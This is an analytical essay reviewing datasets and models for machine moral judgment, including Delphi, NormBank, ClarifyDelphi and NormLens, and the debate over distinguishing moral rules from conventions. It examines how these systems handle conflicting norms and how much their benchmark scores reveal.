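Delphi did less well when it had to choose between good, discretionary and bad, matching the recorded class in 80.4% of free-form cases. The score rises to 93.5% when good and discretionary count as the same class. Jiang and colleagues merged them because the boundary is often unclear. Eating apples, for example, is good but has no strong moral implications. The boundary can matter a great deal when norms conflict. Most people would say that Ross's man ought to stop and help at the accident, not just that he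 may. A model that called stopping discretionary would miss this and still be scored as correct under the merged classes.

A larger problem is that most held-out examples probably contain no conflict between norms. They come from the same sources as the training data, and those sources either filtered out hard cases or recorded one rule at a time. If one example in twenty involved a conflict, a model could get all of those wrong and still score 95%.

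The results with different amounts of training data also suggest that most of the examples are easy. A model trained on 0.1% of the data, or about 1,400 examples, reached 86.9% accuracy, compared with 93.2% when trained on all of it. So most of what the test measures is either present in the model after pretraining or quick to learn. The six-point gain from the rest of the data may include some cases where norms conflict, but Jiang and colleagues do not report accuracy on those cases separately.

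### Compound descriptions

Jiang and colleagues tested whether Delphi learns more from compound descriptions, such as "speaking loudly in a library", than from simple ones, such as "speaking". A smaller T5 model reached 87.1% accuracy when they trained it only on simple descriptions. It reached 89.7% when they trained it on a random sample that included both kinds and was one-seventh the size. They conclude that the variety of the training examples matters more than their number.

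Jiang and colleagues classed a description as compound if it contained a word from a list of prepositions, conjunctions and adverbs, such as "against", "but" and "while". Only about 7% of the training examples contain none of these words, so the compound group is very broad. It includes "eating lunch with a friend" as well as "lying to protect a friend". They call this measure a proxy for complexity, and it is an even rougher proxy for conflict between norms.

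A simpler explanation for the difference in accuracy is that the random sample, unlike the simple descriptions, resembled the test examples, which come from the same collection and are mostly compound. Models usually do better on tests that resemble their training data, so the gain of 2.6 points may have little to do with learning how one consideration modifies another.

### The 259 hand-made situations

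A second test is more relevant to how norms compete. Jiang and colleagues wrote 259 situations by starting with a simple action and adding or changing details, as in the families about phone calls and libraries. Delphi judged 88.7% of them correctly. GPT-3, a general-purpose language model that OpenAI released in 2020, scored 72.6% with 30 worked examples in its prompt, which gives the 16.1-point lead that Jiang and colleagues report. GPT-3 did better with only three worked examples, scoring 75.4%, which reduces Delphi's lead to 13.3 points.

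GPT-3 tended to keep its first verdict as the descriptions became more complicated. GPT-3 and Delphi both gave a negative verdict on mowing the lawn at night, but only Delphi's verdict changed when the description added that the person lived in the middle of nowhere. The norm against noise protects neighbours, so it doesn't apply when there are none. GPT-3 also gave the verdict "good" for exploding a nuclear bomb to save your child.

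Jiang and colleagues then looked at how the verdict changed when they added context to a simple action. Delphi's verdict moved in the same direction as people's judgments in every case. When they also required the size of the change to match, agreement fell to 74.5%.

Ross's account helps to explain the difference between these two results. To get the direction right, a model has to identify whether a new fact counts for or against an action, as a promise is a reason to go to the meeting and the accident is a reason to stop. The size of the change depends on how much the fact counts, which also determines how a conflict is settled. Delphi got the direction right in every case but the size wrong in roughly a quarter of them. A model can therefore identify every relevant consideration and still reach the wrong verdict when they conflict.

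With only three classes, the test measures the size of a change coarsely. It can tell a change from bad to discretionary from a change from bad to good, but it misses an act becoming less bad without becoming acceptable. The test is also small, and the people who built Delphi wrote it, choosing details that clearly make a difference, such as being drunk behind the wheel or having no neighbours. A perfect score on direction is therefore less surprising than it would be for situations collected from real disputes.

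### General-purpose models on the same data

Jiang and colleagues also compared Delphi with OpenAI's models on held-out judgments from the Commonsense Norm Bank. Delphi scored 92.8%, while GPT-3 scored 60.2% without worked examples and 82.8% with 30 of them. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 scored 79.4% and 79.5% without worked examples. Jiang and colleagues conclude from these results that large models need explicit moral teaching before they can fully predict people's judgments.

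GPT-3's 60.2%, the lowest of these scores, is not directly comparable with Delphi's 92.8%. GPT-3's figure is the average of its scores for choosing the right class, 52.3% in the free-form mode and 68.1% in the yes/no mode, whereas Delphi's comes from human ratings of its phrases. GPT-3 still did badly. A program that gave every free-form description the most common answer, "not bad", would have scored 66.1%, well above GPT-3's 52.3%.

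With 30 worked examples, GPT-3's score for choosing the right class rose considerably, to 68.9% in the free-form mode and 82.2% in the yes/no mode. So few examples can hardly have taught it much about morality, so part of its original gap with Delphi was probably due to unfamiliarity with the task and its labels. Delphi was trained on well over a million examples in the same format. The comparison is now mainly of historical interest, since even GPT-4, released in 2023, is far behind the leading models of late 2026.

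More recent evidence on this data is thin and addresses a different question. In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) gave four models 500 situations from the Commonsense Norm Bank, each in the form "Is this action wrong?" with a choice of three answers. They measured the average probability that each model gave to each answer, but did not compare the answers with the crowdworkers' labels.

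| Model | "It's good" | "It's acceptable" | "It's wrong" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B (Google) | 23% | 43% | 33% |
| Llama 3.2 3B (Meta) | 2% | 17% | 78% |
| Qwen3 4B (Alibaba) | 8% | 81% | 12% |
| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI) | 35% | 36% | 29% |

Given the same situations, Llama tends to call nearly everything wrong, and Qwen tends to call nearly everything acceptable. About a third of the free-form examples in the Commonsense Norm Bank are labelled "bad", so if the 500 situations are typical, Llama and Qwen must disagree with the crowdworkers on many of them. Gemma and GPT-4.1 call close to the right proportion of actions wrong, but these may not be the same actions the crowdworkers judged wrong. Llama, Qwen and Gemma are smaller than Delphi, and none of the four models is among the strongest of 2026, so the results are weak evidence of what a current leading model would do.

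Shaw and colleagues also placed short, irrelevant stories before the situations. After unpleasant stories, such as one about a drunk man who smells bad and grabs someone's sleeve at a train station, Qwen's average probability for "it's wrong" rose from 12% to 33%. After neutral stories, such as one about brushing tangled hair, it rose only to 17%. GPT-4.1's average rose from 29% to 33% after unpleasant stories and to 35% after neutral ones. The stories don't add or remove any norms, so a change in a model's verdict is not by itself evidence that the model has weighed norms.

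## How can data teach a model that a norm gives way in some settings?

In Delphi's training data, a rule had the same label whether or not its situation was included, so comparing two versions of the same rule could not show a norm giving way. Ziems and colleagues built NormBank to supply this kind of contrast by labelling the same behaviour differently according to the circumstances.

### Starting from the behaviour

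The workers who wrote Social Chemistry 101 started with a situation and wrote norms that bear on it. Ziems and colleagues instead gave workers a setting and a behaviour, such as a dentist's office and asking for a toothbrush. The workers then had to think of circumstances that would fit each of three labels for the behaviour, "expected", "okay" and "unexpected". They could tick a box if a label never applied.

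People who start from a situation tend to write the most obvious norm. A worker asked for conditions that make spitting at a dentist's office unexpected must think about who is spitting and when. In an example from Ziems and colleagues, spitting is unexpected if the person is the dentist or a patient who is still checking in. Neither condition applies to a patient rinsing after a filling.

Each entry joins conditions with "and" and alternatives with "or", and the two are easy to mix up. A qualifying test for workers included a draft answer in which eating shrimp at a restaurant was unexpected for a diner who is Jewish and Hindu and vegan and vegetarian. Candidates had to reject the draft because any one of the four would be enough to make eating shrimp unexpected, and hardly anyone is all four.

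Ziems and colleagues devised a scheme called SCENE (Situational Constraints for social Expectations, Norms, and Etiquette) to organise the conditions. It follows the sociologist Erving Goffman, who compared people in social life to actors playing roles before an audience.

| Part of the scheme | Size | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Setting | 129 places | A restaurant |
| Environment | 404 conditions | It is night and the place is not crowded |
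| Roles | 928 | Customer, server |
| Attributes | 578 conditions | The server is an adult man |
| Behaviours | About 113 per setting | Drinking alcohol, going on a date |

Ziems and colleagues prompted GPT-3 for the roles and for both ordinary and unexpected behaviours. Workers then chose conditions from menus or typed their own. The collection has 155,423 norms, with an average of 2.63 conditions each.

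### A waiter and a glass of soda

Conditions together can change whether a behavior is acceptable, even when none of them does so alone. Ziems and colleagues give the example of drinking soda, which is usually okay for a waiter and usually okay while working, but not okay for a waiter who is working.

Suppose a model gave every condition a weight of its own and added the weights up:

score = *b* + *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂

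Here *b* is the score for drinking soda in general, *x*₁ is 1 if the person is a waiter and 0 otherwise, and *x*₂ is 1 if the person is working and 0 otherwise. The model classifies the action as okay if the score is zero or more. If being a waiter and being at work are both harmless, neither weight should be negative. The score for a working waiter is then at least *b*, and the model wrongly classifies the action as okay.

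The sum can fit only if each harmless condition counts as slightly bad. With *b* = 3 and both weights at −2, the score is 1 for a waiter who is off duty, 1 for anyone else at work and −1 for a waiter at work. These verdicts are right, but counting harmless conditions as bad leads to wrong verdicts in other cases. Suppose that slurping the soda also lowers the score by 2. Slurping is then acceptable for most people (3 − 2 = 1) but not for a waiter on a day off (3 − 2 − 2 = −1), although the job has nothing to do with it.

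In other cases, no choice of weights makes the sum match the right judgments. One example is driving, with *x*₁ = 1 for keeping left and *x*₂ = 1 for being in Britain. Keeping right in France and keeping left in Britain are both fine, so *b* and *b* + *w*₁ + *w*₂ must each be at least zero, and so must their total, 2*b* + *w*₁ + *w*₂. Keeping left in France and keeping right in Britain are both wrong, so *b* + *w*₁ and *b* + *w*₂ must each be negative. But these add up to the same total, which can't be both negative and at least zero.

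Adding a weight that counts only when both conditions hold solves this problem. In the soda case, *w*₁ and *w*₂ can then be zero, and a joint weight of −4 lowers the working waiter's score to −1 without affecting anyone else's. But the environment and attribute lists in SCENE contain 982 conditions in total, which would need about 480,000 joint weights, one for each pair, not counting roles, behaviours or groups of three. A model cannot learn each pair separately from 155,423 entries, so it has to generalise from similar cases, for instance from baristas to waiters. Neural networks can represent combinations of conditions, and Delphi's verdicts on calls from a friend and from a boss suggest that it had learned at least one.

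The soda example also differs in kind from Ross's accident. Adding up separate weights is a natural picture of the accident, because the promise and the injured strangers each count for something and the man compares them. The rule about staff drinking applies only when the person is both a waiter and on duty, so nothing is outweighed when a waiter drinks soda on a day off. A joint weight captures when a norm applies, and that is mostly what a model learns from data full of such combinations.

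### What the classifier learned, and from what

To test whether models could learn these patterns, Ziems and colleagues fine-tuned three small language models to predict the label from the setting, the behaviour and the conditions. The best, RoBERTa, reached an F1 score of 72.1 out of 100 and an accuracy of 75.4%. F1 combines how often the model is right when it predicts a label with what share of the true cases of that label it finds.

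The test is fairly demanding because none of its pairings of setting and behaviour appeared in training, and knowing the behaviour alone helps little, since workers tried to supply all three labels for each one. But the score counts each entry separately, and a model has to get all three labels for a behaviour right to identify when a norm gives way. If errors were independent, a model with 75% accuracy would do that only about 42% of the time.

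The quality of the labels is a bigger worry. Ziems and colleagues asked other people to rate the entries their workers had written, and a majority of raters judged only 55% of the entries fully correct. The figure was 61.1% for entries written by a later version of GPT-3 given seven examples in its prompt.

Part of the shortfall may come from the length of the entries. If each condition had an 80% chance of being right, an entry with two conditions would be entirely right 64% of the time, and an entry with three only 51%. Ziems and colleagues also paid workers a bonus for every condition they added, which encouraged detail but probably also some superfluous conditions.

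Annotators also sometimes really disagree. One, who apparently knew the custom, marked honouring one's ancestors as normal for Cambodians at the Cambodian New Year, while another, who apparently did not, marked it as unexpected. In such a case, the annotator who rejects an entry may be mistaken.

Random mistakes do limited damage in a large dataset, because a model trained on many similar entries can learn the pattern despite occasional mistakes, and its predictions can then be better than its labels. But the model also learns systematic mistakes, such as those most workers make about an unfamiliar custom. The 55% figure doesn't show how much of the problem is random and how much is systematic. It does change what the classifier's score means, because a model that matched every label in the test set would still give answers that outside raters often reject.

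Removing the disputed entries would tend to delete the unusual exceptions that NormBank was meant to collect, because people agree more easily on conventional entries, such as that a customer may drink coffee in a café. Ziems and colleagues suggest that GPT-3's entries may be more conventional than those of BART, a smaller model they fine-tuned on NormBank, and raters judged more of GPT-3's entries correct (61.1% against 46%).

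### What "expected" leaves out

The labels are also ambiguous. "Expected" covers both duty and likelihood, and "unexpected" covers both what people forbid or stigmatise and what is merely very unlikely. Two entries that Ziems and colleagues used as examples for GPT-3 show the difference. In one, it is unexpected for a barista to talk about sex in a café, which would offend people. In the other, it is unexpected to grow tomatoes in a garden without a greenhouse in freezing temperatures, which would only damage the crop.

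A label that mixes injunctive and descriptive norms fails when the two differ. In the office with the dirty mugs, leaving one in the sink is "expected" because it is likely and "unexpected" because people disapprove. NormBank allows only one label, so a worker would have to choose, and nothing in the model's training data would identify which meaning the worker intended. Ziems and colleagues deliberately worded the labels in terms of expectation, to describe observable social life rather than what people ought to do, and they warn against using the collection for advice. The warning is sensible because "expected" could mean that someone must do a thing or only that most people would.

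Another NormBank example combines several norms. It is okay to smoke a cigar in a limousine when four conditions hold: the smoker is an adult, nobody else in the car is a young child, nobody is bothered by smoke, and the limousine's rules don't forbid it. These conditions reflect a moral rule about harming children, a norm of courtesy and a company's regulation. The entry makes each of them a requirement with equal force. It doesn't specify which matters most, or what the smoker should do if someone objects after the cigar is lit. NormBank describes exceptions in great detail, but it has no way to represent a norm that is overridden but still matters.

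### Asking for the missing fact

NormBank's workers had to foresee which circumstances would matter, but a system could also ask the user about them. *ClarifyDelphi* (Pyatkin, Hwang and colleagues, 2022) trained a model to ask questions about a situation so that Delphi could revise its first verdict. For example, Delphi's default verdict on offering a person a cup of coffee is that it is nice. Asking "Who did you offer it to?" is useful, because a colleague would be pleased but a toddler should not have coffee. Asking "When did you offer it?" is less useful, because few answers would change the verdict.

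Training such a model requires a measure of how useful a question is. Pyatkin and colleagues first fine-tuned a language model on questions from crowdworkers, five for each of 6,425 situations. They trained a second model to write two answers to each question, one that strengthens the default judgment and one that weakens it. A third model merged each answer with the situation into a single description. Delphi assigned each description probabilities of being bad, okay and good, and the reward for the question was the difference between the two sets of probabilities.

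The measure of difference is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If *P* is Delphi's distribution after the weakening answer, *Q* is its distribution after the strengthening answer and *M* is the average of the two, then

reward = ½ KL(*P* ‖ *M*) + ½ KL(*Q* ‖ *M*), where KL(*P* ‖ *M*) = Σ *P*(*j*) ln [*P*(*j*) / *M*(*j*)]

and the sum runs over bad, okay and good. With natural logarithms, the reward is 0 if the answers make no difference to Delphi and about 0.69 if they lead to completely different verdicts. The probabilities below are invented to show how it works.

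| Question | Answer | Bad | Okay | Good | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who did you offer it to? | A toddler | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.40 |
| | A colleague | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.80 | |
| When did you offer it? | After dinner | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.007 |
| | In the morning | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.70 | |

For the first question, the average *M* is 0.425, 0.15 and 0.425. The toddler's term is 0.80 × ln(0.80/0.425) + 0.05 × ln(0.05/0.425), or about 0.51 − 0.11 = 0.40. "Okay" adds nothing because it has the same probability in both cases. The colleague's term is the same by symmetry, so the reward is 0.40. A reinforcement learning algorithm then adjusts the question model to make highly rewarded questions more probable, and penalizes it for moving too far from the original model.

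Human raters preferred ClarifyDelphi's questions after reinforcement learning. For 44% of them, raters could think of both an answer that would support the judgment and one that would reverse it, compared with 34% before. Always asking a "why" question scored a surprisingly high 37%, which suggests that motives are often the missing fact.

The reward favors questions whose answers change Delphi's judgment, but in another comparison, the questions that changed it most were not the ones people found most useful. Pyatkin and colleagues generated a range of questions and chose the one with the largest divergence. The answers reversed Delphi's verdict 33% of the time, compared with 25% for ClarifyDelphi, but raters could think of both kinds of answer for only 35% of the questions. The reward also counts changes that come from Delphi's errors. Since Delphi approved of genocide that creates jobs,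 a question about the effect on employment could earn a high reward. Pyatkin and colleagues acknowledge that their method inherits Delphi's flaws.

The reward also doesn't distinguish between a norm that is outweighed and one that doesn't apply. In one of their examples, being a snitch is bad, but informing on someone would save a life. Loyalty plausibly still counts there, and the informer may owe somebody an explanation. If the answer had been that the supposed secret was already public, there would have been nothing to betray. Both answers could move Delphi from "bad" to "okay", and the reward depends only on the size of that change.

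### Contexts with reasons attached

*What Makes it Ok to Set a Fire?* (Rao, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) objects that NormBank forces circumstances into fixed categories and that neither it nor ClarifyDelphi explains why a circumstance matters. Its dataset, δ-Rules-of-Thumb, pairs about 115,000 actions from Social Chemistry 101 with 578,000 free-text contexts, each with a rationale. For example, setting a fire becomes more acceptable at a barbecue and less acceptable as revenge. It also becomes less acceptable in a field of dry grass, and the rationale is "because it's likely to burn out of control".

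Language models generated nearly all of this data. Rao and colleagues prompted GPT-3 for contexts and rationales, asked people to rate a sample, and trained a second model, the critic, to imitate the ratings. They trained a much smaller model on the contexts that passed the critic. This model generated new contexts, the critic filtered them, and the best became the model's next training set. After the final and strictest round of filtering, people judged 85.9% of a sample of contexts valid. NormBank's figure is 55%, but its task is harder. A NormBank entry has to lead to the correct label, whereas a context here is valid if it pushes the judgment in the stated direction.

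The labels record only the direction of a change, meaning whether a context makes an action more or less acceptable. They don't show by how much, or whether the action ends up acceptable at all. Unlike a verdict, such a label can mark a theft as more acceptable without marking it as okay, which leaves room for the thief to still owe something. But when Delphi's makers tested it, it already got the direction right in every case and made errors in the size of the change. More data about direction would not obviously correct those errors. Rao and colleagues did ask raters whether contexts changed the judgment slightly or significantly, but they used the answers to evaluate their models, not as labels in the dataset.

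Some contexts come closer to a real conflict. Rao and colleagues mention "when you're camping in a field of dry grass", which combines a good reason for a fire with a strong reason against one. A label on such a context would show which reason prevailed. The rationales could also explain that the losing reason still counts, as a person might say that a fire is unwise even though the campers are cold. But the rationales are meant to justify the direction of the change, and they can do that by mentioning only the winning reason.

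The collection also leaves out extreme cases. Rao and colleagues point out that no reasonable context may justify genocide, but they treat such cases as outside their study because Social Chemistry 101 concerns everyday life. Their models learn to produce contexts that make any given action more acceptable or less acceptable. Training a model only on these examples would expose it to many norms that give way and none that hold in every context, which is a questionable way to prepare a system expected to apply moral rules.

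### When a picture changes the verdict

People often don't mention the circumstance that determines whether a norm applies, because everyone present can see it. *Reading Books is Great, But Not if You Are Driving!* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2023) introduces NormLens, a dataset that uses images to supply this context. For example, the action "reading a book" is paired with a picture of either people on a sofa or someone driving a car. Five people judged each of about 2,000 combinations as wrong, okay or impossible, and explained their answers.

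ChatGPT proposed the combinations, and Han and colleagues kept only those it labelled wrong in the new context. People disagreed with these labels more often than not. The annotators were unanimous on 934 combinations, calling 187 wrong, 350 okay and 397 impossible. They were divided on roughly half of the full set. Inventing situations that overturn a norm is evidently harder than it looks, which is a reason to be less confident in machine-written collections that lack careful human checks.

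The best system in 2023 was GPT-4 working from image captions written by another model. It agreed with people on 74.7% of the unanimous cases, averaged over the three labels, but on only 43.2% when it saw the action without a caption. It recognised 88.9% of the impossible actions but only 61.5% of the wrong ones, which matter most here because the picture overturns a permission. Poor captions may have caused some of these mistakes, and current models read images far better than any system of 2023.

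Han and colleagues then fine-tuned several models on 90,000 examples written by ChatGPT. An older GPT-3 model's score rose from 36.6% to 58.0%, mostly because it learned to recognise impossible actions. Its score on wrong actions rose from 12.3% to 31.0%, but its score on okay actions fell from 97.4% to 69.7%, so some of what looked like learning exceptions was the model rejecting more actions in general.

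NormLens has little to do with one norm outweighing another, because Han and colleagues chose actions that are mostly neutral in themselves, such as taking a photo or using a laptop. People may read a book but rarely have a duty to, so a driver who doesn't read has not sacrificed one norm to another. To test outweighing, the picture would have to show two demands on the same person.

### Conflicts in physical settings

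*EgoNormia* (Rezaei, Fu and colleagues, 2025) tests this with 1,853 questions about short first-person videos. In one video, a hiking partner is stuck in mud. The norm of helping conflicts with the norm of keeping a safe distance, and a model has to choose the best of five actions and the best justification. People got both right 92.4% of the time, compared with 53.7% for the best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. Rezaei and colleagues also read the models' reasoning on 100 tasks and found that errors in ranking norms made up a larger share of better models' mistakes. This suggests that ranking remains difficult after a model has learned which norms are relevant.

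The approved answer in the hiking example is to move to dry ground first, rather than stepping straight in or walking away. This respects both norms, so the case may not be a norm conflict in the strict sense. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *NoRA*, found that people frequently disagreed with EgoNormia's preferred actions because those choices gave too little weight to safety and coordination. In their own video benchmark, annotators list the visible facts, the reasons those facts support and several reasonable actions before choosing one. On 20 clips that two people annotated independently, agreement was 0.91 for the reasons but only 0.61 for the chosen action. People can evidently see the same considerations and still rank them differently. The annotations link each reason to the actions it supports, but they don't record when one reason defeats another.

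In *Where Norms and References Collide*, Abrams, Eskandari Miandoab and colleagues (2026) tested conflict more directly. A person gives a robot an ambiguous instruction, such as "pick it up", and the robot has to work out which object the person means. "The mug" is probably a clean one if the task is to serve drinks and a dirty one if the task is to wash up. Only two of the dataset's nine categories involve a conflict. In one, a tidying robot should deal with hazards, such as a broken plate on the floor, before dirty items. In the other, a robot tidying a library should remove dirty items from the floor before dealing with books.

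GPT-4.1, the strongest model Abrams and colleagues tested, chose the intended object in 57.0% of all 9,000 questions. It scored 99.6% when they added a list of the norms and a description of the scene in formal logic. Adding the logic alone gave only 59.6%, so it doesn't explain the improvement. The categories are of equal size, so even if every remaining error fell in a single conflict category, GPT-4.1 would have scored over 96% there. The model could evidently follow an order of priority once someone had written it down, but had difficulty working out the order from the scene.

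Newer models have similar difficulty with norms they cannot know in advance. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *NormGym*, placed models including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in simulated communities with arbitrary hidden rules, such as which door to leave by. The models could watch others be publicly penalized for breaking the rule. The best model later completed its task without a violation in 55.3% of trials. Each community had only one hidden norm, so the experiment tested learning a norm rather than ranking several.

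The robot that clears away the broken plate is the closest parallel to Ross's man at the accident. The hazard comes first, but the dirty dishes still need washing afterwards, so the norm about dishes is outweighed but not cancelled. The dataset records only which object the robot should pick up, so a robot that cleared away the plate and never washed the dishes would still get full marks.

The conflict categories also have a weak foundation. Abrams and colleagues generated their 2,000 conflict questions from only eight scenes that they had tested on people. Participants could select more than one object, and they chose the intended object alone in 37% of responses about hazards and 31% of responses about the library. They often chose it along with others, and it received the most votes or tied for the most in each scene. But with so few responses choosing it alone, the results are weak evidence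 for a fixed order of priority.

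## Do these systems tell a broken convention from a moral wrong?

One way to settle a conflict between norms is to ask what kind of norm each one is. Suppose a dinner guest notices that the stranger opposite is choking. To help, she has to interrupt the host's speech and climb over two people, which is bad manners. Hardly anyone would hesitate, and if asked why, most people would say that manners matter less than a life. A system that puts odd table manners and cruelty under one label can't use this distinction. It labels both interrupting the speech and letting the stranger choke "bad", so the labels can't be used to choose between them.

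Distinguishing conventions from moral wrongs would not settle every conflict between norms. A guest who praises an overcooked roast puts manners ahead of honesty, and few people object. A system can also reach the right verdict without making the distinction, as Delphi does for shouting in a burning library, but it then depends on having seen similar cases in training.

### Ketchup on a salad

Fraser, Kiritchenko and Balkır (2022), in *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?*, tested whether Delphi makes the distinction. They used 16 short descriptions of unconventional but harmless behaviour, which psychologists had written for research on moral judgment. In one, a man puts ketchup all over his chicken Caesar salad. The psychologists had collected ratings from 330 people aged 18 to 40, who gave such behaviour an average of 0.2 on a wrongness scale from 0 to 4. Delphi classed 11 of the 16 as wrong,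 including the ketchup, and none as discretionary (up to the individual).

The other five must have been classified as positive. That is a small mistake at most, because Delphi sometimes pairs the positive class with a phrase as mild as "it's ok". The 11 negative verdicts are more serious, possibly because people seldom write rules about behaviour nobody minds, so the model may associate descriptions of odd behaviour with complaints.

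Some of Delphi's disagreements with the 330 people may also arise because its negative class is so broad. The people were rating wrongness, whereas the class covers anything a crowdworker might call rude, gross or unwise. Ketchup on a Caesar salad is arguably gross, which makes Delphi's verdict on it more defensible. But a user can't tell from the class alone whether an act is wrong or just unappetising.

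Fraser and colleagues also gave Delphi five stories that the psychologist Jonathan Haidt and his colleagues had designed in 1993 to be disgusting but harmless. In one, a family cooks and eats their dog after a car kills it, because they have heard that dog meat is delicious. Haidt's team had found that people whose ethics centre on personal freedom and harm were unlikely to condemn such acts. Delphi's answers to moral questionnaires had put personal freedom first, so Fraser and colleagues expected it to be lenient, but it judged all five acts wrong.

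Many people share these verdicts. Haidt's team interviewed people in Philadelphia and two Brazilian cities, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, poorer and less educated participants in all three were more likely to treat the acts as moral wrongs. Almost nobody thinks the ketchup is wrong, but Delphi put it in the same class as eating the family dog, so that verdict is clearer evidence of a failure.

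### The dispute behind the merged categories

Jiang and colleagues, who built Delphi, deliberately merged moral and conventional norms. They cite other researchers for the view that there is "no conceptually coherent distinction" between the two. Their sources are a chapter by the philosopher Stephen Stich and two sets of experiments he co-authored, one led by Daniel Kelly and the other by Daniel Fessler.

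All three challenge the view of Elliot Turiel, who asked young children about swings and chewing gum and showed that they respond differently to different rules. His results clearly refuted the belief of his teacher, Lawrence Kohlberg, that small children understand "wrong" only as "likely to be punished". The dispute is about Turiel's stronger claim that three features of moral judgments go together: the act is wrong everywhere, it is wrong whatever the authorities say, and it is wrong because it causes harm or injustice or violates someone's rights.

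Stich (2019), in *The Quest for the Boundaries of Morality*, compares this claim with the way scientists define gold. They start with samples everyone agrees are gold and look for properties that those samples share and other metals lack. Similarly, if the three features reliably occur together in clear moral cases and are missing in clear conventional ones, psychologists have found out what a moral judgment is. Many studies support the pattern. Their participants ranged from toddlers to adults, came from several countries and religions, and included autistic children.

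Stich argues that people sometimes judge harmless acts to be wrong everywhere and regardless of authority, and sometimes think the wrongness of a harmful act depends on time, place or permission. Children in traditional Arab villages in Israel, for example, thought it wrong everywhere and regardless of authority for men and women to bathe together or for a child to call a teacher by his first name. Kelly's team suspected that earlier studies had missed the second pattern because they used only playground offences, even when the participants included imprisoned murderers, so the team asked about adult cases. Many participants thought it unacceptable to whip a drunken sailor today but acceptable 300 years ago, and many thought that abusing military trainees was all right if the authorities had not forbidden it.

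Fessler's team asked people in seven societies, five of them small-scale, about acts such as theft, perjury, wife-beating and rape. In all seven, people judged the acts less bad if they happened long ago or far away. In four, people also judged the acts less bad if an authority figure approved of them, and the other three showed weaker trends in the same direction. These results are evidence against a strict version of Turiel's view, but people can think an act less bad in a distant country and still think it wrong there.

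Turiel's defenders reply that the supposedly harmless acts often don't seem harmless to the people who condemn them. When Richard Shweder found that Hindus in Bhubaneswar, India, thought it a grave wrong for a son to eat chicken the day after his father's death, Turiel pointed out that they believed the meal would keep the father's soul from salvation. The philosopher Shaun Nichols later found that people thought it wrong for a dinner guest to spit in his glass before drinking from it, even if the host allowed it, and he attributed this to disgust. Edward Royzman and colleagues repeated the experiment and asked whether the spitting affected anyone badly. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 71% said that it affected the other guests, and these participants were more likely to condemn it despite the host's permission.

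Critics have also challenged the methods of Kelly's and Fessler's teams. Stich thinks the critics have had little success, but admits he is not impartial. The encyclopedia calls it "very much an open question" whether Turiel's features pick out moral judgments. The evidence is therefore weaker than Jiang and colleagues' wording suggests. Stich calls for much more research before anyone draws a firm conclusion.

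### What each view implies for labels

If Turiel is right, a dataset should have separate labels for moral rules and conventions, and annotators could use his questions to assign them. Jiang and colleagues instead left out even the rough categories that Social Chemistry 101 had.

Stich's view doesn't justify this. He expects that the judgments people now call moral will turn out to be of several kinds, and that researchers may one day study those kinds separately and drop the word "moral". That is a reason to replace one doubtful label with several more precise ones. A dataset could record whether an act would still be wrong if an authority allowed it, whether it would be wrong in another country, and whether it hurts anyone, without assuming that one answer predicts the others.

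Such answers would help with conflicts whichever side is right. A worker might say that loud talk in a library would be fine with the librarian's permission, which identifies one way to cancel the norm. If another says that no permission could excuse hitting a reader, that is some evidence that the norm would survive a change in the library's rules. Collecting these answers would take considerable work, since asking three more questions about each of 292,000 rules of thumb would add almost 900,000 answers.

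However, the kind of norm an act breaks does not show how serious the breach is. Participants in Turiel's studies thought it was worse for a boy to wear a dress to school than for someone to steal an eraser, although they would have called the first a breach of convention and the second a moral wrong. The philosopher Victor Kumar has proposed making seriousness part of the definition of a moral judgment. Stich objects that most people would probably think it worse to go naked to their grandmother's funeral than to steal an eraser. A system that always put moral rules first would get such comparisons wrong, so a dataset would need to record how serious a breach is as well as what kind of norm it breaks.

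### How much "rude" and "wrong" preserve

Delphi's three classes merge conventions with moral rules, but the phrases it outputs are more varied. It labels throwing a metal ball "dangerous", throwing a meatball "rude" and killing a bear "wrong". A user could treat "rude" as a sign of a broken convention and "wrong" as a sign of a moral offence.

The training data support this only in part. In examples from Social Chemistry 101, the phrase comes from the rule, so a crowdworker chose the word "rude." The other three sources of free-form examples had no such phrases, so Jiang and colleagues derived them from the class, in two cases by sampling from a list they had written. These sources supply about 193,000 of the 1.16 million free-form examples, or roughly one in six. In those examples, the phrase reflects a human judgment of whether the act was good or bad, but not of whether it was rude or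 wrong.

The main tests also show little about whether Delphi chooses the right word. For automatic scoring, Jiang and colleagues sorted about 1,000 phrases into positive and negative, so "rude" would count as correct even if the crowdworker had written "wrong". The human raters judged only whether a phrase was plausible, so they might accept either word for an action such as reading a friend's diary.

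Some of Delphi's published verdicts use "rude" for a moral offence and "wrong" for what is mostly a breach of convention. Ignoring the boss's call during working hours is "wrong", while mowing the lawn with a mower stolen from a neighbour is "rude". Theft is one of Turiel's standard examples of a moral offence, and answering the phone at work is mostly a matter of what the employer requires. Anyone who ranked the two acts by these verdicts would treat ignoring the call as worse than the theft. The word "rude" may have come from the mowing, since people often complain about the noise. Delphi's phrase for lying about a library fire likewise fits only the noise.

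Other phrases don't separate moral norms from other kinds of advice. In *A Word on Machine Ethics*, a critique of Delphi, Talat, Blix and colleagues (2021) note that Delphi answers "it's bad" to drinking soy milk with a soy allergy, which is unhealthy but hardly unethical. It answers "you shouldn't" to drinking coffee as a Mormon, which presumably reflects a religious rule. They add that "should" is ambiguous in the questions too. Whether someone should do their homework may depend on what they want, what they are trying to achieve or what the rules require, and Talat and colleagues think only the last could make it an ethical question.

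The phrases are therefore a useful hint for ordinary acts that resemble a crowdworker's rule, but less so when a description involves two norms.

### Inside 14 language models

A model's answers could merge moral and other norms even if the network handled them separately. In *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026) looked for separate handling inside 14 models, made up of a basic version and a version trained to follow instructions for each of seven models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. The study appeared in November 2026 and did not include Delphi.

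Liga and colleagues wrote pairs of phrases that differ by a word or two, so that one version is better than the other by a single standard.

| Standard | Better version starts | Worse version starts | Both versions continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morality | Comforting | Mocking | a crying child at the playground |
| Etiquette | Greeting | Avoiding | the host when you arrive at a party |
| Prudence | Inspecting | Forgetting | the tent before the first camping trip |
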